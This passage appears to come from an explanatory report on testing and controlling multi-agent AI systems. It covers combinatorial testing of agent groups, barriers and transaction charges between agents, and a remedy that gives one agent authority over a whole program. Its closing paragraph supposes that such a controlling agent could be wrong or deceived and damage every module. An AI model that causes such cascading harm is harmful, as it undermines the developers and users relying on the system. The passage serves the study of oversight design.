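Testing agents together works best when one company builds the team and controls who is in it. On a public website or in a market, agents from many developers meet in combinations nobody chose. Fifty kinds of agent can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even before anyone changes their instructions or updates a model. Hammond and colleagues add that developers might have to test their agents together, and that commercial secrecy could make that difficult. The problem may grow quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says it is plausible that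 agents will come to deal with one another more than people deal with each other or with agents.

The Eastport panel could plan to reduce interaction between the parts of its system, but AI agents are often useful because they interact. The agents in the financial example cannot produce a report without passing their results along. Tomašev and colleagues propose barriers between parts of the market and perhaps small charges on transactions between agents. These could slow a dangerous chain of events, but they would also slow useful work, and a company that accepted them might lose customers to one that did not.

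The remedy that worked best for Srinivasan and colleagues also reduces decentralization, because it gives one agent authority over the whole program. That agent can repair a mistake in any module, but if it is wrong or deceived, it can also damage every module. A developer who appoints a safety lead therefore needs to test that agent more thoroughly than the others.
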